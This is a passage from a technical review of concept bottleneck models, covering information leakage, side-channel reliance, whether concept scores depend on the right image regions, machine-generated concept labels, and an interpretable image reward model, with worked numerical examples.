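These vectors can carry much more information than the concept itself, and the aggregator receives all of their entries. A linear aggregator has a list of weights $w_i$ for each concept $i$. Changing the concept from absent to present changes the output by $w_i^\top (e_i^+(x) - e_i^-(x))$, which differs between images because both vectors depend on the image. "Black wing" could therefore raise a species' score in one photograph and lower it in another. No single weight describes the concept's effect, although it can still be calculated for a given photograph.

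In experiments by Almudévar and colleagues, concept embeddings leaked more information about the withheld attributes than an ordinary network's internal numbers did on MPI3D and CIFAR-10. On Shapes3D they leaked less, 15.8% compared with 45.5% for the ordinary network.

### How much passes outside the concepts

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish whether a model's calculation is readable from whether its predictions rely on the concepts. These properties are easy to confuse when the aggregator is linear. For example, if a side channel consists of a single number that encodes the class, a linear layer on top of the concepts and this number can give the concepts no weight and copy the class from the side channel. The calculation is readable, but the concepts play no part in it. Conversely, a model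 can predict only from concepts but combine them with a neural network that nobody can read.

To measure reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra run a model twice. The normal run uses the side channel as computed from the image. The other run replaces it with a value or distribution that does not depend on the image, such as its average distribution over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the proportion of images on which the two predictions agree:

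$$\mathrm{SIS} = \Pr\big(\hat y_{\text{normal}}(x) = \hat y_{\text{concepts only}}(x)\big)$$

With 1,000 test images and a measured score of 60%, the inequality they use to bound the sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%, instead of the 58% to 62% they print. They report that existing models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels. Adding the disagreement between the two runs to the training loss reduces this reliance and improves interventions, and a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for these gains.

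A readable aggregator can itself increase the reliance. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts fully determine the label, but no weighted sum of the two can represent the rule. If a side channel supplies the product $c_1 c_2$, the exact answer is

$$c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2.$$

Both concepts now have a weight of 1, which suggests that each always counts in favour of "yes". But when one concept is already present, adding the other changes the answer to "no". The concept list is complete, but the model still needs the side channel here because its aggregator is too simple.

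SIS is based on how many decisions change when the side channel is turned off, so it can be high simply because one class dominates. If 90% of X-rays are healthy, a model could take every diagnosis from its side channel, predict "healthy" whenever the channel is off, and still score 90%. SIS also doesn't measure leakage in the concept scores themselves. The tiger model would score 100% because it has no side channel, even though its only concept score separates the animals by leaked information.

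### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Experts cannot foresee every concept that a task needs, annotation is expensive, and concept models are less accurate than ordinary networks even when language models write the lists. A model without leakage cannot use relevant information in the image that the listed concepts do not cover, so it cannot identify reptiles well from a list that leaves out "scales". Since people are reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that useful models need some leakage and that researchers should learn to control it.

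Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the representation meets two conditions. First, it must split into a part for each named concept and a residual part $r$. The residual must contain nearly all the information about the label $y$ that the input $x$ provides beyond the true concepts $a$, so that $I(y; r \mid a) \approx I(y; x \mid a)$. Second, information about a concept that matters for the label must be in that concept's own part, which is the part that an intervention changes.

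To encourage this, developers add a term to the training loss. They replace every concept score with its true label $a$, leave the residual alone, and penalise errors in the resulting prediction:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \text{average of } L_Y\big(f(a, r(x)),\, y\big)$$

If the aggregator is flexible enough and $L_Y$ is the usual classification error, the lowest possible value of this term for a given residual is

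$$H(y \mid a, r) = H(y \mid a) - I(y; r \mid a).$$

Training cannot change $H(y \mid a)$, so it lowers the error by putting information that the concepts lack into the residual. The formula does not guarantee that the residual will leave out information the concepts already contain. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training tends to avoid this duplication because using the supplied concept labels is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

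The main experiment kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A hybrid model combined them with 500 unnamed numbers, and a comparison model used the 22 concepts alone with independent training. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the comparison model 47.6%. The hybrid also responded better to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can ruin interventions, and several leaky models barely responded to corrections until $L_{\text{int}}$ was part of their training. But the results refute the claim that leakage always prevents interventions from working.

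Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and the comparison model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two comparison models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.01 with the comparison model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who accepts the comparison model's weights as an explanation should reject the hybrid's.

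Readers can learn little about the combined effect of 500 smaller weights from a list of the five largest. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 1, 500 unnamed numbers each have a weight of 0.1, and all of them vary independently with variance 1. The named concepts then contribute 5 × 1² = 5 to the variance of the output, and the unnamed numbers contribute 500 × 0.1² = 5. Half of the variance therefore comes from numbers whose weights are not on the list. The ranking of the weights also depends on the units of the unnamed numbers.

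The unnamed numbers contribute to the real model's accuracy. The hybrid was right on at least 49% of the photographs that the comparison model got wrong. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the comparison model with all 22 concepts corrected, so better concept scores cannot explain the difference.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that explanations from an incomplete concept list are partial even without leakage, and that claims about lost interpretability are untestable unless critics define the term. The objection about definitions applies to much of the literature, but linear models can be tested precisely by checking whether the contributions of the named concepts, plus the constant, add up to the output. In the comparison model they do, so they fully account for its calculation, even though an incomplete concept list limits how well it can identify birds. The hybrid's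 sum also includes 500 unnamed terms, so the named contributions only partly account for its calculation.

The defence is partly right about the weights. In the tiger example, $L_{\text{int}}$ sets "striped" to 1 for both animals, so no weight on it can separate them, and the model has to get the difference from its residual. If this term dominates training, the unnamed numbers carry the information that would otherwise leak into the named concept. The weights on named concepts can then fairly describe how the model uses those concepts when the residual stays the same, but they do not explain the predictions that the residual determines. Someone presenting such a model could show the total contribution of the 500 unnamed numbers beside the contributions of the 22 concepts, and use Debot and Marra's test to report how many predictions change when the unnamed numbers are switched off.

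## What in the image sets a concept score

A concept score can be free of leakage and still come from the wrong part of the image. Suppose every bird with black wings in a collection also has a black head, and no other bird does. A concept predictor could compute its "black wing" score from the head alone. Every black-winged bird would score 1 and every other bird 0, so the concept accuracy would be perfect. If the weight is 2.0, the explanation "'black wing' added 2.0" would describe the calculation correctly but wrongly imply that the score came from the wings. The error would show only when someone photographed a bird with a black head and white wings, which would also score 1.

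To find out what in an image sets a concept score, researchers have computed which pixels the score is sensitive to, or altered part of the image to see whether the score changes. You can't determine this from the weights or from concept accuracy on the same collection of images.

### Saliency maps of bird parts

A saliency map shows how much each pixel affects a chosen output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes. Integrated gradients adds up that rate along a path from a baseline image, such as random noise, to the real one.

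Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for concept scores on the CUB bird photographs. They used training photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg.

The maps looked much the same for jointly and independently trained models, so the label error used in joint training can't be the only cause. But CUB's concept labels are assigned by species, so they still give independently trained models information about the species.

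Margeloiu and colleagues concluded from a few example saliency maps that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. That is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and they conceded that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured how far the most salient pixel for a concept was from the point marking the named body part. They found that pixel with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant. The distance averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide, although the model's concept accuracy was 96.85%. Two random points in a square 190 pixels wide are also about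 100 pixels apart on average, so the most salient pixel may be no closer to the named part than a random point on a large bird.

For most body parts, integrated gradients gave distances about a third longer on the same model, so some of the measured distance comes from the saliency method rather than the model.

A saliency map can't establish whether a concept score measures the concept it is named after. Suppose a concept predictor judges how dark a wing is by subtracting the brightness of the body from the brightness of the wing, which cancels out the lighting. A saliency map will mark the body as strongly as the wing, even though the score measures the wing correctly. The body acts as a suppressor here, and Wilming and colleagues showed that gradients and integrated gradients both assign importance to suppressors. A network may also need the rest of the bird to locate the wing. Conversely,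 a map confined to the wing doesn't show that a "wing color" score responds to the wing's colour rather than its shape.

### Changing the rest of the image

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it. A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside that region leave the score alone. Write $R_j(x)$ for the region of concept $j$ in image $x$. Their strictest measure is the largest change in the score that anyone can produce from outside the region, averaged over concepts:

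$$\max_{x'} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big| \quad \text{with } x' = x \text{ inside } R_j(x)$$

They search for $x'$ by repeatedly adjusting the outside pixels in the direction that moves the score most. (They call the result "locality leakage", but it is a different quantity from the information leakage in concept scores.)

The first images were synthetic, with one to eight positions that each held a triangle or a square. Each concept was the presence of a particular shape in a particular position. The shapes were independent, so a network could not learn to predict one from another. Every network reached perfect accuracy, yet changes outside a concept's region could still move its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on deliberately altered images brought the average change below 0.6 without lowering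 accuracy. These changes moved scores more in deeper convolutional networks, but depth did not have the same effect in fully connected ones.

This worst-case measure shows that some artificial pattern elsewhere in the image can overturn a score, which is a concern if someone might tamper with the images. In an ordinary photograph, the rest of the image may still have little effect on the score.

A masking test is closer to ordinary use. Raman and colleagues put a black patch over a concept's own region, then over an unrelated concept's region instead, and recorded how much the first concept's score changed each time. Besides CUB, they used COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. If a predictor satisfies locality, the values in the first column below should be large and those in the second close to zero.

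| Images and model | Change when its own region is hidden | Change when another region is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes, standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic shapes, concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB, standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embeddings | 0.024 | 0.020 |
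| COCO, probabilistic embeddings | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding the body part named in a concept changed the concept's score hardly more than hiding a different part. A black patch could look like black plumage, so the researchers repeated the test with patches of the average colour and got the same pattern. Hiding the belly, for example, changed the scores for the back by 0.10. The comparison between the columns is better evidence than the small numbers in the first column, because most concepts are absent from any one bird, and hiding a white tail should not raise a model's "black tail" score.

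The standard network on synthetic shapes had the worst possible score on the strict measure, 1.0, but did well under masking. However, the researchers also write that they left the synthetic images out of the masking test, so those two rows need some caution. If the figures are right, the network normally relies on the correct shape, although an engineered pattern elsewhere in the image can change its output.

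Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embeddings, and a variant that models each embedding as a probability distribution, may help with locality, but their own masking results give this little support. With concept embeddings on synthetic shapes, masking the right region had nearly the same effect as masking the wrong one. The probabilistic variant did best on COCO in relative terms, but its scores barely changed whatever was hidden.

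Another measure is the largest difference in a concept's score between images with the same label for that concept. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced this difference. After training on half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on synthetic shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. Some of the difference may come from the image region that shows the concept, since two black wings can differ in size, angle and lighting.

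Correlated concepts give a simple reason why a predictor can ignore the named region and still be accurate. If tail colour matches chest colour on 97% of birds, a tail score copied from the chest will be right 97% of the time. Raman and colleagues generalise this to several clues. Suppose $s$ known concepts each take some value in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, and each such value settles the missing concept with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. They then bound the error of a predictor that uses only those clues by

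$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s .$$

The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, assuming they occur independently. Plumage colours tend to occur together, so extra clues will usually help less than the formula suggests.

### Accurate labels and varied combinations

CUB's labels can reward a concept predictor for using the wrong part of an image. Furby and colleagues noted in 2023 that male and female mallards look different but share one set of labels. If a branch hides a bird's tail, the label still gives the tail's colour, so the predictor can only get it right by using something else.

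In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and varied the data. They generated 10,000 images, each showing three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the hand's rank in three-card poker. They measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card the concept named. An even spread would put a third on each card.

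When the cards came in many combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their relevance on the right card, compared with 30% to 40% for an ordinary network trained without concept labels. In another version, each rank always had the same three cards. The two and four of hearts appeared only together, so the network could not learn from the labels which was which. Relevance was on the wrong cards for most concepts, although concept accuracy was 99.99%, the highest of all the versions.

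This comparison answers part of the objection to saliency maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation failed to find the named parts of birds, but it found the named cards when the data let the network distinguish them. The method can therefore find the right region at least when objects are rigid, separate and easy to recognise. Bird parts adjoin each other, and a network may need to see several parts to recognise one part.

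Appearing in varied combinations was not always enough for the network to locate a card. In the fixed version, the four of clubs and the four of diamonds each appeared in two different hands. The network located the four of clubs well, but the four of diamonds isn't among the cards that the researchers report as having a high share of relevance.

Their results on real images were mixed. They trained on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports, and used 13 findings such as "fracture" and "edema" as concepts. Concept accuracy was about 75%. Two radiologists had outlined where findings were visible in a set of test images, and at best just under 40% of positive relevance fell inside the outlines. Nearly the same share of negative relevance did too, so this is weak evidence that the model had found the right signs. When the researchers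 kept only X-rays with a single common combination of findings, the maps for all the findings present looked alike. Even so, the restricted models put more relevance in the right place for some findings, including "lung opacity".

The two research groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The synthetic shapes and the varied card hands both had accurate labels for each image and concepts that occurred in many combinations, and the scores mostly depended on the right object. CUB has neither property, and its scores did not depend on the right body part. In COCO, where labels describe what is in each photograph, hiding the right object changed the scores somewhat more than hiding another object did. Good labels could plausibly fix the problem for photographs, but this has not yet been demonstrated, because the clear successes are all on artificial images.

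### Scores from vision-language models

Most developers lack good concept labels for each image, and many use a vision-language model instead of human annotators. The score may then be wrong about whether the concept is present, regardless of which pixels it used. Sometimes no part of the image corresponds to the concept. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found "a Mohs hardness of 10" in the label-free method's concept list for birds, and "a trackpad or mouse" in VLG-CBM's.

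To test the labels themselves, they gave each image collection's own list of concepts to three machine annotators: CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that answered a yes-or-no question about each concept. The collections were Shapes3D, CUB and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with attributes such as "eyeglasses". The table shows precision (the share of the machine's labels that were correct) and then recall (the share of the collection's own labels that the machine recovered), averaged so that rare and common categories count equally.

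| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The annotating models did worst on the simplest images, which show coloured solids in an empty room. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-generated scenes differ too much from the photographs the models were trained on.

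The high figures on CUB probably overstate how well the models detected concepts in the images. The prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 began with the image's class, which for CUB is the species, so the model could answer from general knowledge of that species. The human labels its answers were compared with were also the same for the whole species. Grounding DINO may have benefited similarly, since in the original VLG-CBM method it searches each image only for concepts listed for that image's class.

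On CelebA, LLaVA-Phi3 was given each person's gender, the class the finished model has to predict, before it labelled concepts such as "wearing lipstick" and "mustache". The model trained on these labels scored 0.99 on a leakage measure with a maximum of 1.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, compared the finished models on these collections and on Derma, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions. Each cell below gives performance on the task, then on the concepts. The task figure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best. The concept figure is the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. (The 2025 paper reports concept AUCs as low as 0.17, which do not match the later values for the same kinds of model, so the table uses the later ones.)

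| Images | Collection's own concept labels | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.68 |
| CelebA | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| CUB | 0.69, 0.97 | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.91 |
| Derma | 0.68, 0.91 | 0.51, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.50 |

Models often perform well on their task despite the mismatch, so good task performance is no reason to trust their concepts. On CelebA, both machine-labelled models beat the one trained on human labels, although their concept scores were not far above guessing. On CUB, the label-free model nearly matched the human-labelled one, although its scores ranked birds slightly worse than chance on the average concept. As with the Roman-law concepts, an aggregator can use any score that separates the classes, whatever its name. On Derma, poor concepts did come with poor task performance, so a bad task result is a reason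 to check the concepts.

These annotators were small and cheap even by the standards of 2025, and Debole and colleagues left larger models to future work. Their figures can't be assumed to hold for the best current vision-language models, or for reward models such as VisionReward that are trained on the particular questions they answer. Each needs its own comparison with human labels.

A few hundred accurate labels can be enough to predict concepts well. In 2026, Debole and colleagues took the existing concept labels for only 340 images from each collection and fitted a Gaussian process for each concept. This statistical model estimates an image's score, and the uncertainty of that score, from labelled images with similar embeddings. With CLIP's embeddings, concept AUC ranged from 0.82 on CelebA to 0.95 on Shapes3D. An ordinary concept model trained on 340 labelled images reached 0.80 to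 0.92, so much of the improvement over machine labels comes from the accurate labels. The Gaussian process helped most on CUB and Derma, and its predicted probabilities were far closer to the true frequencies than those of the other models.

The researchers did not test which pixels the improved scores depend on. On CUB, the model could make the new scores agree with the labels by identifying the species.

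## An image reward model tested with known and unknown attributes

An image reward model predicts how much people will like a picture made for a given text prompt. If its weights are readable, they can look like a list of what people value, but there is no reference to check them against, as there is when ornithologists compare a bird classifier's weights with a field guide. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with readable weights and tested it first on real human ratings, whose causes nobody knows, and then on an artificial target whose causes they chose themselves.

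### How reward models are trained and used

Developers usually train a reward model on votes. People see two images made from the same prompt and pick the better one. The model gives each image $x$ a reward $r(x, t)$, where $t$ is the prompt, and the difference between two rewards sets the predicted chance that people prefer the first image:

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \sigma\big(r(x_1, t) - r(x_2, t)\big)$$

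Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 give a 73% chance. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the votes people cast.

If the reward is a weighted sum of concept scores, the difference between two rewards is

$$\sum_j w_j \big(c_j(x_1) - c_j(x_2)\big).$$

The constant $b$ cancels, and the second image serves as the baseline for the first. Explaining why the model prefers one image to another therefore doesn't require choosing a baseline, unlike explaining a single image's reward.

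Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-n selection, a generator makes several images for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the generator to maximise the average reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Both uses favour whatever raises the reward, including things that people don't care about.

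*A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) calls ImageReward the first large-scale reward model designed for text-to-image generation, and notes that some later methods train the generator on preferences without a separate reward model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a reward model trained on millions of votes with rubrics, which break a judgement into explicit criteria.

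A single reward doesn't show whether an image scored well because it matched the prompt or because it looked attractive. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested this by fixing the image and checking which of two captions the model preferred. On Winoground, where the captions put the same things in different arrangements, the reward model PickScore was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. HPSv3, a larger reward model, scored 66.9%, although the vision-language model it started from had scored 83.4% before training on votes. Su and colleagues suggest that models trained on votes learn to judge looks instead of the match to the prompt, because two images usually differ in style, flaws and content at once, and looks alone can predict many votes. Scoring named attributes separately seems a natural remedy.

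### A weighted sum of twelve attributes

Collins and colleagues used a concept bottleneck model whose concepts were attributes of an image or of its match to the prompt. They trained the two stages sequentially.

The inputs were fixed embeddings of the prompt and the image. The prompt embedding came from CLIP. The image embedding came from the first layer of a network trained to predict aesthetic quality, because CLIP's image embedding had captured aesthetic properties poorly in early trials. The concept predictor was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a separate output for each attribute. A logistic regression then combined the predicted probabilities into a reward. The comparison model used the same kind of neural network but predicted the reward directly from the embeddings.

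Machine-learning models produced the attribute labels. The researchers asked PaLI, a vision-language model, questions such as "is the image bright?" to label eight image qualities: distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny. The other four attributes recorded whether the image matched the objects, adjectives, actions and relations in the prompt. To label these, a method called VQ² turned the prompt into questions with expected answers, and a question-answering model estimated how likely each answer was to be right for the image. The researchers averaged the estimates for each attribute and applied a cut-off to get a yes or no.

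An image counted as a match for a group when its prompt produced no question for that group. "Orange juice" mentions no action, so every picture of orange juice should count as matching the prompt's actions. The "actions" label therefore also depends on whether the prompt mentions an action, which the concept predictor can learn from the text embedding. A weight on "actions" could partly reflect how people rate pictures for prompts that mention no action.

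### Predicting real ratings

The human ratings came from *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024). For each of 1,338 prompts, nine annotators rated four images on a scale of 1 to 4 for use as a phone background, a presentation slide or a T-shirt graphic. Collins and colleagues averaged all nine ratings of each image and converted the average to "good" or "not good". They trained on half the prompts and kept a quarter for testing.

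The model trained directly on ratings predicted held-out ratings better than the concept models did, and it needed fewer labels. The researchers had expected the attributes to help most when training examples were few, since they add information about each image. Adding the four prompt-matching attributes to the image qualities improved the concept model, but it still performed worse than the direct model.

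However, the comparison changed two things at once. The direct model could use anything in the embeddings and combine it in any way, whereas the concept model could use only a weighted sum of twelve scores. The difference in results could come from the attribute list, the weighted sum, or both. Training a small neural network on the same twelve scores would have helped to separate these explanations.

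The researchers also tested whether the direct model's better predictions led to better choices of images. They generated new images for the test prompts with another model and selected 194 pairs on which the two reward models disagreed strongly. Three people compared each pair. They preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of the 582 votes (about 149) and the concept model's choice in 24.9% (about 145), and were unsure in 49.5%. These results give no sign that the direct model chose better images, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for either model.

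People were even less sure about most of the individual attributes. They answered "unsure" in 62.5% of votes on which image was more captivating and 63.6% on which was more visually compelling, but in only 31.3% on which was more distorted. The images in these pairs may have been similar in these respects, since the researchers chose them for their rewards and not for their attributes. Annotation time ranged from 12.8 seconds for "funny" to 56.1 for "distorted", compared with 52.7 for the overall preference. Collecting all eight image judgements would take about 3.5 times as long as collecting the overall preference.

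In the concept model fitted to these ratings, the prompt-matching attributes received most of the weight. Weights are comparable only after accounting for how much each score varies, so this alone doesn't show that people care more about whether an image matches the prompt than about how it looks. Counting images as a match by default may well have reduced the variation in the prompt-matching scores.

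Human attribute ratings also conflict with this result. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images overall and on six attributes. Overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Both results could be right, since a correlation is not a weight, and the newer generators in the later study may have left out objects less often. Still, the weights from the first experiment are poor evidence of what people in general value.

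### A target with known causes

Collins and colleagues did not know which attributes the raters had considered, so they could not tell why the attributes had failed to help. In their second experiment, they replaced the ratings with the output of a decision tree. The tree checks three of PaLI's labels for an image in order (photorealistic, visually compelling, chaotic) and returns "good" or "bad". They used the same images but left out the prompts.

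With only these three attributes, the concept model predicted the tree's verdict better than a model trained directly on the verdicts, likely because the attribute labels identify which check a "bad" image failed and the verdict doesn't. Adding the other image attributes helped little. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the three true attributes and kept only the others.

When the list included the true attributes, the aggregator's weights recovered how important each one was and whether it counted for or against an image. The researchers knew the right answer, so this result supports reading the weights as explanations. When the true attributes were missing, the weight moved to attributes with related meanings, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling".

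The success is limited to an unusually favourable case, because PaLI's labels defined the target and so had no errors relative to it. The experiment shows that the weights can identify which of PaLI's labels determine a target built from those labels. It does not show that PaLI's "visually compelling" label matches what people find compelling, or that people judge images with a tree.

### How a missing cause passes its weight to others

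The substitution is easy to calculate in a linear example where all scores are standardised and the true reward is 0.6 times "visually compelling" plus unrelated noise. "Captivating" has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with "visually compelling". If the model includes both scores, their least-squares weights are 0 and 0.6 respectively. If it leaves out "visually compelling", the weight on "captivating" becomes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

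| Scores in the model | Weight on "visually compelling" | Weight on "captivating" | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0 | 36% |
| "Captivating" only | – | 0.48 | 23% |

Suppose instead that people care about captivating images, with a true weight of 0.48, and not about compelling ones. A model with only the "captivating" score would again have a weight of 0.48 and explain 23% of the variance, so we couldn't tell the two cases apart from the weight or the accuracy.

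With more concepts, the missing cause's weight spreads across the whole list. If $o$ is the missing score and $w_o$ its true weight, the least-squares weight on each remaining concept changes by

$$\Delta w_j = w_o\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the weight on concept $j$ in the best linear prediction of $o$ from the remaining scores. Any concept that helps to predict the missing one picks up some of its weight, including suppressors, which can have the opposite sign.

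In the second experiment, the researchers could tell from the drop in performance that an attribute was missing, because they knew how well the model could do with a complete list. That baseline is unknown for real ratings, so a poor fit could mean a missing attribute, bad labels, or raters who disagree.

The substitution also matters when a developer uses the reward to train a generator. If people value compelling images but the model scores only how captivating an image is, the generator will learn to produce images that score high on "captivating". The two attributes had a correlation of 0.8 in the original images, but training can weaken it by producing captivating images that nobody finds compelling.

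In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot task, foot shape helps determine a robot's type. They left four of the ten foot shapes out of the concept list, and 40% of the test robots had one of those four. Even after a perfect oracle corrected every listed concept, the standard concept model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With the concepts used in the rule that determines type, it classified 91% of the same robots correctly. Three designs that pass extra information around the concepts did not solve the problem, as none beat an ordinary network after corrections.

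A model can also omit an important cause while losing little accuracy. In the same task, having knees counts against one robot type, but the concept predictor could not detect knees better than chance. When the researchers required the knee weight to be zero or positive, it became zero, and training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, a drop a developer could easily accept. But correcting every concept improved this model's test accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight points for the unrestricted model.

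With joint training, the missing cause can also leak into the remaining scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found more leakage with incomplete concept lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. Collins and colleagues avoided this source of leakage by training the attribute scores without the target.

### One weight for a conditional rule

In a decision tree, an attribute can matter only after another check has come out a certain way. A weighted sum can't express this. Take two yes-or-no scores, $p$ for "photorealistic" and $v$ for "visually compelling", and suppose that $v$ matters only when $p = 1$. The sum is

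$$b + w_p\,p + w_v\,v.$$

No single weight $w_v$ works for both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. It has to be zero when $p = 0$, because changing $v$ must not change the output, and nonzero when $p = 1$, because changing $v$ must change the output.

Collins and colleagues give the order of the tree's checks but not the verdict that follows each answer, so consider two possible trees with that order. In the first, an image is good only if it is photorealistic, visually compelling and not chaotic. Suppose each attribute is present in half of the images, independently of the others. Fitting a weighted sum by least squares, with 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. For images that are not chaotic, the outputs are:

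| Photorealistic | Visually compelling | True verdict | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

Making an image compelling changes the verdict from 0 to 1 only if the image is photorealistic and not chaotic. The weight of 0.25 is the average effect over the collection, because a quarter of the images meet both conditions. If 90% of the images were photorealistic and 90% were not chaotic, the weight would rise to 0.81 under the same rule.

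The sum can still classify every image correctly, because only images that pass all three checks score above 0.25, even though the weights misrepresent when an attribute matters. With soft scores, this mismatch can also produce wrong rankings. Suppose one image scores 0.4 for photorealism, 1.0 for being compelling and 0 for chaos, and another scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first image fails the photorealism check and the second passes all three checks. But the weighted sum is 0.35 for the first and 0.325 for the second, so the first ranks higher. This could explain part of the gap between the best concept model and a perfect score in the second experiment, which Collins and colleagues tentatively attribute to the embeddings.

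The weights represent the second possible tree less accurately. Under this tree, a photorealistic image is good if it is visually compelling, and any other image is good if it is not chaotic. With the same collection, the least-squares weights are 0.5 for "visually compelling", −0.5 for "chaotic" and exactly 0 for "photorealistic". A reader would conclude from these weights that photorealism is irrelevant, although it determines which of the other two attributes matters. No weighted sum with a cut-off classifies more than seven of the eight combinations correctly. Since the fitted weights in the experiment did recover the importance of the tree's attributes, the actual tree was probably closer to the first one.

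*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measured how much accuracy a linear aggregator loses when the rule is non-linear. Given the true concept labels of three artificial datasets, a linear aggregator was always right when the rule was linear. After the researchers added non-linear terms to the rules, its accuracy fell to between 68.7% and 85.9%. In jointly trained models, the non-linear rules also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. A jointly trained network could, for example, learn to give a high "visually compelling" score only to images that are also photorealistic. The weighted sum would then match the tree, but the score would no longer measure only whether an image is visually compelling.

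A developer can instead add the product $p\,v$ as another term. The effect of being compelling is then $w_v + w_{pv}\,p$, which can be zero for unrealistic images and positive for photorealistic ones. The model remains readable, but the reader has to consider two weights together, and twelve attributes form 66 possible pairs.

### Machine-made labels and averaged ratings

Collins and colleagues suggest that PaLI and VQ² may have labelled the attributes differently from how people would, which could explain the disappointing first experiment, but they did not compare the labels with human ones. Parthasarathy and colleagues later did so for other models. Of the five general-purpose models they tested, GPT-4o agreed best with people, and its attribute ratings correlated with human ones at between 0.34 for style and 0.50 for the presence of objects. Its ratings of different attributes were nearly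 uncorrelated with each other, whereas several of the human ratings were clearly correlated. Fitted weights depend on how concepts correlate, so machine labels can change the weights even for attributes that the machine labels fairly well. These models date from 2024 and PaLI from 2022, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would label the same images.

Averaging the ratings also removed information. Dutta and colleagues measured agreement among people rating for the same purpose, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.35 for phone backgrounds, 0.44 for presentations and 0.45 for T-shirts. One picture of a hedgehog averaged 2.78 overall, but 2.0 as a phone background and 3.33 as a T-shirt graphic. Part of that gap may come from the raters, because different people rated each image for each purpose.

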